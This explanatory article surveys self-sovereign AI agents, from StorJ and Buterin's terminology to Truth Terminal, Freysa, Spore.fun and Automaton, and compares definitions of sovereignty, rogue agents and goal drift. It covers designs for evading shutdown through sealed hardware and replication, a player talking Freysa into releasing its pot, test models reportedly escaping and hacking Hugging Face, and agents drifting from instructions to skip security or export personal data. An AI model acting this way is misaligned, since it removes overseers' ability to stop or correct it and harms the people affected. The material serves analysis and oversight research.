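# Self-sovereign AI agents: goals and resources of their own, and what they mean for human oversight

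## Where the idea came from and what has been built

A self-sovereign AI agent is an AI system that pays for its own operation with money it obtains, and that no single person or organisation can shut down. Programmers in the Bitcoin community sketched the idea in 2011 for a program with almost no intelligence. Newer AI models have made it seem more practical, and since 2024 several groups have put language models into much the same design. The best-known of these systems have handled real money, but all of them have depended on particular people and companies, usually more than their publicity suggested.

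### The technical parts

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools (a web browser, a command line, a payment account) so that it can carry out multi-step tasks as well as answer questions. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access by the request, while other developers publish theirs for anyone to download. An agent that runs on a private model stops working if the company refuses its requests, but one that runs on published weights needs only a computer whose owner will rent it out.

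*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes a formal definition of the term, divides an agent's running cost into inference (the computation that produces the model's outputs), outside tools, server and storage rental, transaction fees, and failed attempts. For most agents, a sponsor, either a person or a company, pays these costs and holds the accounts, so the sponsor can shut the agent down by cancelling a login or a credit card.

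A program cannot easily open a bank account, because banks require a legal person with identity documents. A cryptographic wallet requires little more than a private key, a long secret number that the holder uses to sign payments. The balances sit on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and those computers accept any payment with a valid signature, whether a person or a program produced it. So a program can hold money in the sense that it can spend it. Anyone else with a copy of the key can spend it too, including whoever installed the program and, often, whoever owns the machine, so an AI said to "own" a fortune may not have sole control of it.

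Smart contracts are programs that live on a blockchain, where every computer in the network runs the same code and checks the result. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains that nobody, not even the person who wrote a contract, can alter or end it after its release unless its code allows it. A contract can hold funds and pay them out according to set rules. Running a language model on a blockchain is far too expensive, so the AI part of an agent has to run on ordinary hardware that belongs to someone.

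Two further technologies limit that person's control over the agent. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area inside a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and its administrators. Through remote attestation, the chip can also issue a cryptographic proof of exactly which program it is running, so a distant user can check that nobody has tampered with it. If an agent keeps its private key in this sealed area, the computer's owner cannot read it. The owner can still unplug the computer, but an agent that lost one host could, in principle, hire another. This has drawn interest to decentralised computing markets, where many independent owners rent out their machines for cryptocurrency and smart contracts handle the payments. Hu and Rong name io.net and Render as networks that do this with the graphics chips AI models run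 on, and Phala as one that combines it with sealed hardware.

### StorJ

In December 2011, Bitcoin and rented servers were the only parts of this that existed in usable form. Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, thought they were nearly enough. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, was elaborating on an idea that a forum user called julz had posted earlier that year, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*. His example was a website that stores files. A user sends enough bitcoin to cover a day of hosting and one download, then uploads the file. Each further day and each byte transferred reduces the balance, and the site deletes the file if the balance stays negative too long. Anyone can pay to keep any file online.

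Such a site needs little upkeep and has an income. Maxwell proposed letting the program spend that income on itself. Many hosting companies already took bitcoin and let customers order servers automatically, so a copy of the site could rent a second server, install itself there and pay from its revenue. Each copy would set prices according to its own costs, and those with lower prices would attract customers and multiply.

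The program could not find new hosting companies by itself, "due to a lack of sufficiently powerful AI", so Maxwell had it buy the knowledge from people. A copy ready to reproduce would invite bids for a script explaining how to install it on a new service, and each bidder would put up more than the full cost of the new copy. The parent copy had no way to distinguish a good script from a fraudulent one, so the terms had to make cheating unprofitable. The parent would test the child, pass customers to it while monitoring its behaviour, and take a share of its profits. If the child failed to pay or customers complained, the parent would shut it down and keep the bidder's money. If the child did well, the bidder would get the investment back with interest, and the parent would give up its access, leaving the child in control of itself.

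That last step matters most for human oversight. Maxwell wrote that a copy could run indefinitely "without any controlling human intervention" and would deal with people "as a peer, not as a tool". He also suggested that copies might use web forms to order the paperwork for forming corporations, with charters that limited what the human owners could do.

Maxwell's text reached a wider public when Jeff Garzik, another Bitcoin developer, reprinted it on his blog in January 2013. Garzik (2013), in *StorJ, and Bitcoin autonomous agents*, described the design as theoretically possible, and stressed that he meant "possible" and not merely "plausible". (A later data-storage project called Storj is unrelated.) Nobody is known to have built the design as Maxwell described it.

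The Bitcoin Wiki page that grew out of these discussions discussed two weaknesses. The first was theft by the host, since a company that rents out a server can read what is on it, including a wallet's key. The proposed remedy was close to what developers now do with trusted execution environments. A newly installed copy would create its key inside protected hardware and prove remotely that it had done so before its parent sent the start-up money. The second weakness was gullibility. "Merely dumb programs" cannot judge whom to trust and have no recourse to the courts, so people would find them easy to swindle, a problem that a much cleverer kind of program turned out to share thirteen years later. The proposed remedies were paying tiny amounts by the minute or the second and using human arbitrators.

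### Buterin's vocabulary

Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, generalised the idea in *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (2013), which described networks that run their own computation over thousands of servers and also hold a Bitcoin balance. The following spring he tried to sort out the terminology, which he said nobody understood.

*DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014) places autonomous agents at the far end of a scale of automation. Such an agent doesn't depend on any particular person. People may have to build the hardware it runs on, but nobody has to know that the agent exists. Buterin gave a computer virus as an existing example and, as a benign one, a cloud-computing business similar to StorJ that uses its profits to rent servers and installs itself on them. He then described increasingly versatile versions of that business.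 The simplest could rent only from a fixed list of companies, while a better one could work out how to rent from any provider, given a link to its website. The next version could upgrade its own software, and the one above that could discover and enter new industries, which is one step short of general AI. Language models have since supplied much of what the intermediate versions required.

In Buterin's scheme, a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, also has internal capital, meaning property it can use to reward people, but it depends on people to do much of its work, with "automation at the center, humans at the edges". A plain decentralised organisation has human decision-makers who follow rules written in code. Buterin distinguished the two by how they treat members banding together to steer the outcome, which counts as a fault in a DAO but is how a plain decentralised organisation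 makes decisions.

Buterin applied the test to Bitcoin and called it a DAO with an imperfection. In 2013 one version of the Bitcoin software accepted a block of transactions that another version rejected, and the ledger split in two. The operators of the large mining pools agreed in an online chat to back one branch, which overtook the other within six hours. Most users approved. Bitcoin is famous for having nobody in charge, yet a handful of people could change its course by talking to each other. The episode is a reason to question any claim that no one can override a decentralised system, because a small group may have that ability and never have needed to use it.

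### A word borrowed from elsewhere

Neither Maxwell nor Buterin called these programs self-sovereign. That word came from the field of digital identity, where it meant almost the reverse. On 26 April 2016 Christopher Allen, a co-author of the specification for the TLS security protocol, published an essay called "The Path to Self-Sovereign Identity". He complained that a person's online identity belongs in practice to a company or a government, which can withdraw it. Earlier reformers had wanted to put users at the centre of identity systems, but Allen wanted them to be "rulers", in the words of the entry *Allen (2016) The Path to Self-Sovereign Identity* on his website. The essay set out ten principles, which are listed on the site of Blockchain Commons, an organisation that publishes his work. Every right on the list belongs to human users, who must, for example, have an existence independent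 of their digital identity, control that identity, have access to their own data and consent to its use.

Blockchain developers applied the phrase to software. Hu and Rong report that by 2026 these developers were calling agents "self-sovereign" when the agents held private keys and could pay for their own computing. The term partly fits, because in both cases holding your own key is meant to keep any company from cutting you off. But Allen wanted to stop institutions from switching off people's digital lives, while an agent's keys protect the program from people who might shut it down.

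Allen has not endorsed that turn. In a tenth-anniversary post for Blockchain Commons (2026), he complained that organisations whose interests differ from those of the people he meant to protect had used "self-sovereign" in regulatory filings and venture pitches. That complaint was about companies in general. He addressed AI agents more specifically the same year, also for Blockchain Commons, arguing that an agent should act under the authority of a principal (the person it works for), within a scope that person has set, and with duties of good faith and loyalty.

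### Truth Terminal and Freysa

Truth Terminal, the first AI to become famous for having money, began as a joke. Andy Ayrey made the bot and gave it an account on the social network X in 2024. Helm's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* describes him as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. The bot ran on Meta's Llama 70B, a model with published weights, which Ayrey had trained further on his own conversations with a version of Anthropic's Claude. Its posts were obscene, mystical and often funny. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen talked to it, asked for its wallet address and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey confirmed the payment was a grant to improve the bot.

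Truth Terminal received larger sums in October, after cryptocurrency traders created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or $GOAT, from themes in the bot's posts. The bot endorsed it. $GOAT is a memecoin, a token with no business behind it whose price depends on attention. Within about a week, its market value (the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens) was just under $300 million, and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. The token's market value later peaked at $1 billion, but Truth Terminal held only a small fraction of the tokens.

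Truth Terminal wrote the posts, but Ayrey chose which ones to publish and controlled the money they brought in. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explained that the model produces branching possibilities and that he selects among them. He also told the press that he checked posts before they went out, and he said publicly at the time that he managed the wallet himself. People have since told this as a story of an AI that raised its own capital. Hu and Rong, for example, write that Truth Terminal "autonomously operated" its account and independently secured Andreessen's money.

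According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, the bot's growing holdings also counted as Ayrey's personal property under existing law, which raised tax questions, and he set up a Truth Terminal Foundation to hold the wallets and intellectual property. In January 2025 Ayrey, not the bot, sold part of its holding in another memecoin, Fartcoin, to private buyers (Jakobson, *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*). Truth Terminal had income from gifts and from speculation by its admirers, but it never had a way to keep running against Ayrey's wishes, and he does not seem to have claimed that it did.

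Anonymous developers launched Freysa in November 2024 as a game about control of money. The agent guarded a pot of cryptocurrency under instructions never to release it, and players paid a rising fee for each message trying to persuade it otherwise. Most of each fee went into the pot. After 481 failed attempts, a player convinced the model that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming payments, then announced a $100 contribution. The model "approved" the contribution and sent the player the whole pot, about $47,000. Freysa earned real income, but the money came from people trying to take the pot, under rules its developers had written and on a system they had set up. The Bitcoin Wiki's worry about gullible programs still applied to a program that could hold a conversation, and if anything that ability gave the player a way to deceive it.

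### Spore.fun

Spore.fun went further than either and is also the best documented. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, the network of sealed hardware, launched it on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Hu and Rong (2025) watched it for four months for *Spore in the Wild*. They collected more than 17,000 posts by the original agent, traced transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the developers.

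Each agent began by issuing its own memecoin, which it advertised on X. It was to use the proceeds to pay for its computing in Phala's enclaves. If the market valued the coin at $500,000, the agent could reproduce by copying its settings with random changes, giving the child a wallet and launching a new coin for it. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as fourteen days, the agent was to shut itself down and its remaining funds would go to a common treasury. Under the project's rules, only an AI could create an AI, and people could take part only as spectators, traders or voters.

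Hu and Rong observed every stage of the cycle and counted thirteen descendants over four generations, with two in the first, six in the second, four in the third and one in the fourth. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen were gone, but the original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

The agents' abilities had little to do with what happened in between. Enthusiasm for memecoins drove up the first children's prices almost at once. Automated traders called snipers watched the parent's public wallet and bought up a child's coins the instant they went on sale, which ruined the launch for everyone else and wiped out an early generation. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches. This annoyed legitimate buyers, so they wrote another patch, which ran several trial launches and announced only one that looked free of snipers. Meanwhile, trolls found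 that they could repeat an insult until it filled an agent's memory and appeared in its posts. Two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, did diverge on their own after a couple of weeks of different conversations. Adam's account rejected any human features in its offspring, while Eve's welcomed suggestions from the public. The result is striking, but the difference was in what two language models wrote after reading different material, and Tong then turned it into two sets of rules for their descendants.

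The two papers by Hu and Rong disagree about how sovereign the Spore.fun agents were. The 2026 paper presents Spore.fun as a case in which even the person who deploys an agent cannot terminate it alone. The 2025 case study reports that the developers had a "killswitch" and could end any agent at will. The case study is the better evidence because it rests on the observations and the interviews. It also reports that X could cap an account at 2,400 posts a day, demand a verified phone number for automated access, and suspend accounts it judged inauthentic. An agent that depends on advertising a coin on X for its income cannot survive long without X, however well its enclave protects its key. Phala was not a neutral host, since the team that ran the experiment came from Phala.

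### Automaton

In February 2026 Sigil Wen announced Automaton, a program he described as the first AI able to support itself, improve itself and reproduce with no person involved. His company, Conway Research, published the code for anyone to run. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen argued that every login and checkout on the web is designed for a human customer, and that an AI with a wallet and a way to pay in stablecoins (cryptocurrency pegged to an ordinary currency) could rent computers and buy domain names without anyone's approval.

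Conway Research's documentation for *Automaton* says of the program, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." A person installs the program and writes its first instruction, the genesis prompt. The program generates a wallet, uses it to sign up for services, and then repeats a cycle in which the model assesses its situation, calls a tool and reads the result. With plenty of credit, it uses one of the best models available. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks, then cuts computation to a minimum while it looks for any source of revenue. It stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful automaton can create a child by renting a new machine, funding the child's wallet and writing its genesis prompt. It can also rewrite its own code, except for a short "constitution" that requires it to avoid harm even if that means stopping.

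The automaton resembles StorJ, but with a language model in place of the bidding for scripts. Buterin, whose 2014 guide had imagined something similar, objected publicly within days. Despite the phrase "No human operator required", the documentation describes a good deal of human involvement. The creator has full rights to audit every change the agent makes to itself, and can top up its balance with a command. The wallet is created on whatever machine the creator chose, and Conway Research mentions no sealed hardware that would keep the wallet's key from the machine's owner. Automatons run on Conway Cloud, for which Wen said he was buying more servers himself. The models on offer there included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on "Sovereign AI" as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* points out that a wallet does not decentralise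 an agent whose intelligence comes from a central supplier. Any automaton on the standard set-up depends on Conway Research to keep serving it and on its model's owner to keep selling access.

About three months after the launch, SourcePulse's *automaton* page showed that 4,524 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the project, a measure of programmers' curiosity. The documentation gives no revenue for any automaton, so it doesn't show whether any has covered its costs.

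## What makes an agent self-sovereign

Spore.fun's agents met the blockchain developers' test for self-sovereignty, which was to hold a key and pay for computing, although the team behind them could shut down any of them. Two groups of researchers published stricter definitions in 2026. Both definitions depend on whether any single party can shut the agent down, but they differ on what protects an agent from shutdown and whether it must earn its own income.

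### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that keeps itself running on resources it acquires and manages, and that can plan and act online with no continuing human involvement. They break this down into four properties:

- Operational independence: the agent can carry out tasks without a person supervising it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can obtain, manage and spend enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
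- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, which makes it "practically difficult" for any one actor to shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

Qu and colleagues do not require a self-sovereign agent to have goals of its own, so an agent could fully qualify while doing exactly what its developer told it to do. They limit their analysis to agents that keep the top-level objective their developers set, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. They chose this restriction to make the risks easier to analyse, and they treat agents that revise their own objectives as a separate and poorly understood problem.

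They also arrange the properties into four levels. At Level 1, the agent can use tools and work through long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop it at any time. Almost every agent in commercial use is at this level. Truth Terminal was too, because Ayrey held its wallet, although Qu and colleagues describe it as a partial form of self-sovereign agent.

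A Level 2 agent controls its own funds, and its expected income at least covers its running costs. Its sponsor can no longer stop it by refusing to pay. The company that hosts it can still disable it, however much money it has, because it depends on a single machine or account that the company can shut down. A profitable automaton with no child agents would be at this level.

At Level 3 the agent treats machines as disposable. It rents new ones, passes on its keys, memory and instructions, and resumes work there, creating a family of copies. Shutting down one machine achieves little. Hosting companies would have to remove copies faster than the agent starts new ones, which would normally require them to act together. But if all the copies depend on one company's private model, that company can stop the whole family. The developer can do the same if the copies draw on a single wallet that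 the developer can empty. Qu and colleagues point out this dependence on the wallet, and they expect developers to favour such wallets at first because developers would make money through them.

A Level 4 agent can also test and install changes to its own strategies and code. A Level 3 agent may fail when a website changes its rules or its line of work stops paying, but a Level 4 agent can look for another site or line of work. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach", because the agent keeps running whatever its developer wants. It could still run out of money, and many parties acting together could hinder it, for instance by watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no agent has reached this level.

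In the levels, an agent learns to earn before it learns to spread. That is one possible order, but a computer worm spreads across thousands of machines without earning anything, by taking the computing power it needs. The definition doesn't require an agent to get its resources legitimately, so an agent running on stolen computing power could arguably have resource autonomy too. The levels are more useful for forecasting how developers would build such an agent than for measuring how hard it is to stop.

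### Sovereignty as the absence of override power

Hu and Rong define sovereignty as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". Override power is the ability to step in decisively when something must stop, change or end. In ordinary computing, it is clear who has this power. A cloud provider can terminate a virtual machine, a platform can suspend an account, and a regulator can order a company to do either.

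Hu and Rong use "sovereignty" narrowly, to mean a kind of control. In political theory, sovereignty usually involves a claim to rightful authority. The political scientist Stephen Krasner, whom they cite, separates authority (a recognised right to do something) from control (the ability to do it, with or without a recognised right). A sovereign agent in Hu and Rong's sense resists termination, but it doesn't rule anyone or have a right to be left alone.

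In Hu and Rong's account, an agent's sovereignty comes from the infrastructure it runs on. An agent on a company's cloud may be highly autonomous, but it isn't sovereign because the company can end it. The same code would have some sovereignty if it ran in sealed hardware on a decentralised network, with smart contracts handling the coordination. Hu and Rong call the underlying systems' resistance to interference by a single party "infrastructural hardness", and they assess it layer by layer, from physical cables up to the agent itself. Sovereignty can also be partial, as when an agent has sole control of its money but depends on the platform X for its audience.

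They contrast this with the sovereignty of states, which depends on recognition by other institutions and can disappear if those institutions withdraw it. An agent on hard infrastructure can fail because the network collapses or the money runs out. A court can order its termination, but even people willing to comply may be unable to.

### Where the definitions disagree

The two definitions differ most plainly on money. Qu and colleagues require an agent to support itself. Hu and Rong list economic resilience as one of several things that make infrastructure hard, so under their definition an agent with a large enough gift of money could be sovereign for as long as the gift lasted. The definitions also differ on intelligence. Hu and Rong accept that something following rigid rules can be highly sovereign, while Qu and colleagues exclude any system that cannot plan or adapt.

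They also disagree about what makes an agent resistant to shutdown. An agent might run fifty copies on ordinary rented servers at ten companies and replace any copy it loses, without using sealed hardware or smart contracts. Qu and colleagues would put it at Level 3 or 4. Hu and Rong write that an agent on a centralised cloud has low hardness "regardless of the AI's sophistication". Yet each company can end only the copies on its own servers, so none has unilateral override power over the whole agent, which makes it sovereign by Hu and Rong's own definition. Their definition holds up better than their explanation of it, because an agent can escape any single party's control either by using hard infrastructure or by moving quickly between ordinary hosts.

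If the infrastructure protects the agent, an overseer has to be able to change the infrastructure. If the protection comes from the agent's ability to move between hosts, how quickly hosting companies share information and act on it matters more than the design of any one host.

It is also unclear what counts as a single party. Suppose an agent has one copy at each of two cloud companies. Neither company can shut it down alone, but they could easily do so together. If both are in the same country, its government could order them to act, and Hu and Rong count regulators among the holders of override power. If a government counts as a single party, the agent is not sovereign until it has spread across jurisdictions or onto machines whose owners courts can't readily find.

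In autumn 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, added another definition in a report by Ben Hayum, also called *Sovereign Agents*. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) described the report's concern as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task. According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post in which an AI agent goes through the report, a "persistent" agent operates outside human control but has a fixed goal with an end point, while a "sovereign" agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. In this account, an agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep its model and computing running and revise its own directives. Only "expanded" sovereignty includes acquiring resources, resisting shutdown, growing a distributed population, coordinating agents and self-improvement.

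A humorous blog post is weak evidence for the exact wording of a policy report, but if its summary is right, the CNAS definition nearly reverses that of Qu and colleagues. Under the CNAS definition, goal revision is essential and acquiring resources is optional, whereas Qu and colleagues require agents to acquire resources and set goal revision aside. An agent with a permanent instruction to maximise revenue falls between the two CNAS categories, because its goal is fixed but has no end point. Forecasts about "sovereign agents" are hard to compare unless forecasters say which kind they mean.

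### Autonomy is a separate question

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent works without continuous human direction. Hu and Rong treat it as independent of sovereignty, which gives four combinations.

| | One party can stop it (low sovereignty) | No single party can stop it (high sovereignty) |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | Truth Terminal: Ayrey chose its posts and held its wallet | A smart contract with fixed rules and no built-in way for anyone to change or halt it |
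| High autonomy | A coding agent that works alone for hours on a company's cloud | A Level 4 agent; no known system qualifies, and Spore.fun's developers could end their agents |

People tend to overlook the smart contract. It has no intelligence and makes no plans, but if its code contains a mistake, it will keep executing that mistake. Hu and Rong note that halting it takes agreement among a large majority of the computers that validate the blockchain. People can therefore override a smart contract, but doing so is slow and requires many of them to take part.

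A better model makes an agent more autonomous but not necessarily harder to stop. Changing where the agent is hosted can make it harder to stop, even with the same model. A capable enough agent could arrange that change itself, and most of what Qu and colleagues describe is this path from the bottom left of the table to the bottom right.

### Going rogue

A rogue agent acts outside what its developers or operators permit, whether or not anyone can shut it down. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, concluded in a 2026 essay for Hyperdimensional that the agents were rogue but not truly sovereign, because they never copied their weights or tried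 to obtain replacement computing power. They ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout, so someone could have unplugged it as a last resort.

Some experts thought that even "rogue" was too strong. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked to do, but had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. He thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and didn't imply that the model had developed malicious goals. Hobbhahn's usage is more practical because it doesn't require anybody to work out a model's motives.

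OpenAI had the power to stop the agents, but Booth reports that they were active over a weekend and that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. An agent can run unchecked for a time simply because the party able to stop it hasn't noticed. This falls short of sovereignty, because that party can stop the agent once it notices, but until then the victims may not see much difference.

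An agent can also be sovereign without being rogue. Ball says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Such agents would be doing what their developers wanted. Ball uses "rogue" in two ways, though. He calls the OpenAI agents rogue because no human had approved what they did, but when discussing policy he uses the word for agents that commit crimes, as opposed to those that do useful work. An agent deliberately released to commit fraud would be rogue only in the second sense. Once a developer has permanently given up control of an agent, it is hard to say whose permission it could exceed, so it is clearer to ask whether it breaks the law or does harm.

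Ball also stretches the definition he borrows. He takes operational independence to mean that an agent can decide what it wants to do, whereas Qu and colleagues mean only that it can carry out tasks without real-time oversight. Many commercial agents can already do that.

"Loss of control", a common phrase in AI policy, combines the two ideas. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse the unwanted results. The OpenAI agents departed from their constraints that way, but OpenAI could still stop them. If someone released a self-sovereign agent on purpose, its operator could become unable to prevent, limit or reverse unwanted results even if the agent stayed within every constraint its developer had given it.

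### Legal personality and Bostrom's "sovereign"

Legal personality is a separate status that lets its holder own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An agent can spend from a wallet without it. Institutions grant legal personality and can take it away. A company has it, for example, but its shareholders or a court can still wind the company up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "sovereign" in another sense in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he sorted possible superintelligent systems by the job they would do. An oracle answers questions, and a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad, possibly very long-term objectives.

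Bostrom's term "sovereign" refers to the breadth of a system's job, not to whether anyone can stop it. A sovereign of his kind might run in a single building and have an off switch. Maxwell's StorJ, by contrast, would have had a narrow job and nobody in charge. An open-ended mandate also doesn't require superintelligence. Qu and colleagues observe that users now give agents instructions as broad as "make money" and leave them to work out the rest, so an ordinary Level 1 agent can have a small version of the mandate Bostrom had in mind.

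### Hard cases

Suppose a programmer pays for a server three years ahead, sets an agent running on it and dies. Qu and colleagues open with a similar case, an agent that might carry on after its operator loses interest or disappears. But the programmer was only one of the people who could have stopped this agent. The hosting company can still switch off the server, and an executor may be able to get into the account. If the agent earns nothing, it is at Level 1 and will stop when the prepaid time runs out. If it earned enough to renew the rental, it would reach Level 2, but the hosting company could still shut it down.

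A botnet is a network of computers that a criminal has infected and controls remotely. Qu and colleagues mention botnets as a precedent for rare systems with large effects. Police find them hard to take down because the infected machines belong to thousands of people in many countries. The operator can usually order the machines to stop, however, so someone has override power, and on a literal reading of Hu and Rong's definition the botnet is not sovereign. But override power protects people only if its holder is willing to use it or the law can reach the holder. If the operator lost the ability to give orders, the infected machines might keep running with nobody in command, which would make the botnet more sovereign even though it was no more intelligent.

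Bitcoin has no owner who could switch it off, and it pays the people who run its computers in transaction fees and newly issued coins. Hu and Rong therefore consider it highly sovereign, with very little autonomy. Mining-pool operators steered it in 2013, but they had to act together to do so, so their influence does not count against its sovereignty. Bitcoin fails Qu and colleagues' test because it makes no plans and people write and install every change to its software.

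A charitable trust seems to share much with a self-sovereign agent, though it isn't a computer system. It holds property that its trustees must use for a purpose the founder chose. It can support itself from its investments for centuries, and the founder generally cannot take the money back. But the trustees are people, so the trust still depends on human involvement, and a court can replace them or, in some circumstances, change the purpose. Its independence is institutional in Hu and Rong's sense, since the law creates it and an identifiable authority can override it. A trust may well be more independent of its founder than an automaton is of its creator, but it causes less alarm because a court can intervene.

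Many blockchain developers would call an agent self-sovereign if it earns its own income, keeps its wallet key in sealed hardware and has copies in several countries, even when one person holds a key that can stop every copy. It would not qualify under either of the stricter definitions, whether or not that person ever uses the key. If the stop key is divided among five people so that any three of them can use it, no single party can stop the agent. It then satisfies Hu and Rong's definition, yet people still control it. Banks and armies split dangerous powers in the same way to guard against one person's error or malice. An agent that three known people can halt within a minute is under much closer human control than one that could be halted only by hundreds of strangers in different countries, although no single party can stop either of them.

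## When an agent's goals are its own

Whether anyone can stop an agent is a separate question from where its goals come from. A self-sovereign agent can still follow its developer's instructions, and an agent with goals that nobody gave it can run on a company's server, where the company can quickly shut it down. The phrase "its own goals" also has at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of "its own"

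In the weakest sense, an agent has goals of its own if it chooses sub-goals to serve an aim someone else gave it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes most current AI systems this way. A passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the taxi decides when to change lanes. An automaton told to cover its costs might decide to sell logos, although its creator never thought of that.

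A goal can also be the agent's own because training produced it without anyone intending it. The model would have this goal whatever instructions its operator wrote.

An agent might also be able to revise its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake. Chai and Railton point out that people and other natural agents do this all the time, and that fixed responses would leave them less able to adapt. An AI agent that can edit the file holding its instructions has the means to do the same, though being able to edit the file doesn't give it a reason to.

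In the most demanding sense, a goal is an agent's own when the agent endorses it, meaning that it has considered the goal and wants to be guided by it. An agent could revise its goal without endorsing the new one, for example by adopting a goal it found on a web page without weighing it up. It could also endorse a goal that it has no way to change.

Qu and colleagues' definition of self-sovereignty requires only that an agent choose its sub-goals, and Hu and Rong's doesn't require even that. Only the CNAS definition, as the blog post reports it, requires that the agent be able to revise a goal. None of the definitions requires the agent to endorse its goals.

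Qu and colleagues warn that even an agent with a fixed aim of steady revenue may discover that illegal work pays better and move towards it, changing only its sub-goals. They also assume that language models are not self-conscious and keep following instructions, and they concede that most existing agent systems would collapse if this were false. Researchers have tested part of that assumption by checking whether agents stick to the aims they are given.

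### Keeping an assigned aim

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. They put four models in charge of a simulated share portfolio and told each either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Shares that served one goal worked against the other. News stories and emails from stakeholders pushed the agent towards the opposite goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score compared each run with one without this pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into shares that served its assigned goal when there was no pressure, and 60% under pressure, scored 0.2.

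All four models drifted across 20 runs of each version. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" sharply reduced the drift.

In another experiment, Arike and colleagues gave an agent the lasting goal of reducing emissions, but it first had to make money until the fund reached a target. They were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system adopts a means, such as money, as a permanent objective. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 rounds of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. Even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), its only lapse was to keep a few shares it should have sold. A self-sovereign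 agent with any purpose besides profit would also spend much of its time earning money for the sake of something else, and for far longer than 64 rounds.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making record with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with gibberish, the models that had drifted most tended to have the most trouble returning to work. This suggests that a drifting agent is copying the pattern of its earlier behaviour rather than pursuing a new aim, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

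Newer models drift less, but some still drift after taking over from a model that has already drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with models released up to late 2025. These models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds under the same kind of pressure. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds and had a newer model take over its portfolio and message history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the trading tests. Most models recovered from a similar handover in a simulated hospital emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

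Self-sustaining agents are designed to make this kind of handover. An automaton changes models as its balance rises and falls, and a Level 3 agent passes its memory to each new copy. If a weak model makes mistakes while the balance is low, a stronger model could later repeat them.

Agents also drift from instructions more readily when the drift favours certain values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave three coding agents twelve tasks in a row, with standing instructions that favoured one value over another and comments planted in the code that argued for the opposite. In one version, the instructions told GPT-5 mini to save time by skipping a security check, while the comments argued for security. By the ninth task, it was breaking the instruction in every run. When the roles were reversed, it was far less likely to give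 up security for speed. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from privacy, and in some runs it exported personal data it had been told to anonymise. The comments may not have been equally persuasive in both directions, and an agent may reasonably treat a security reviewer's warning as a newer instruction. Still, the pattern suggests that an assigned goal competes with values the model learned in training.

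### Preferences that nobody asked for

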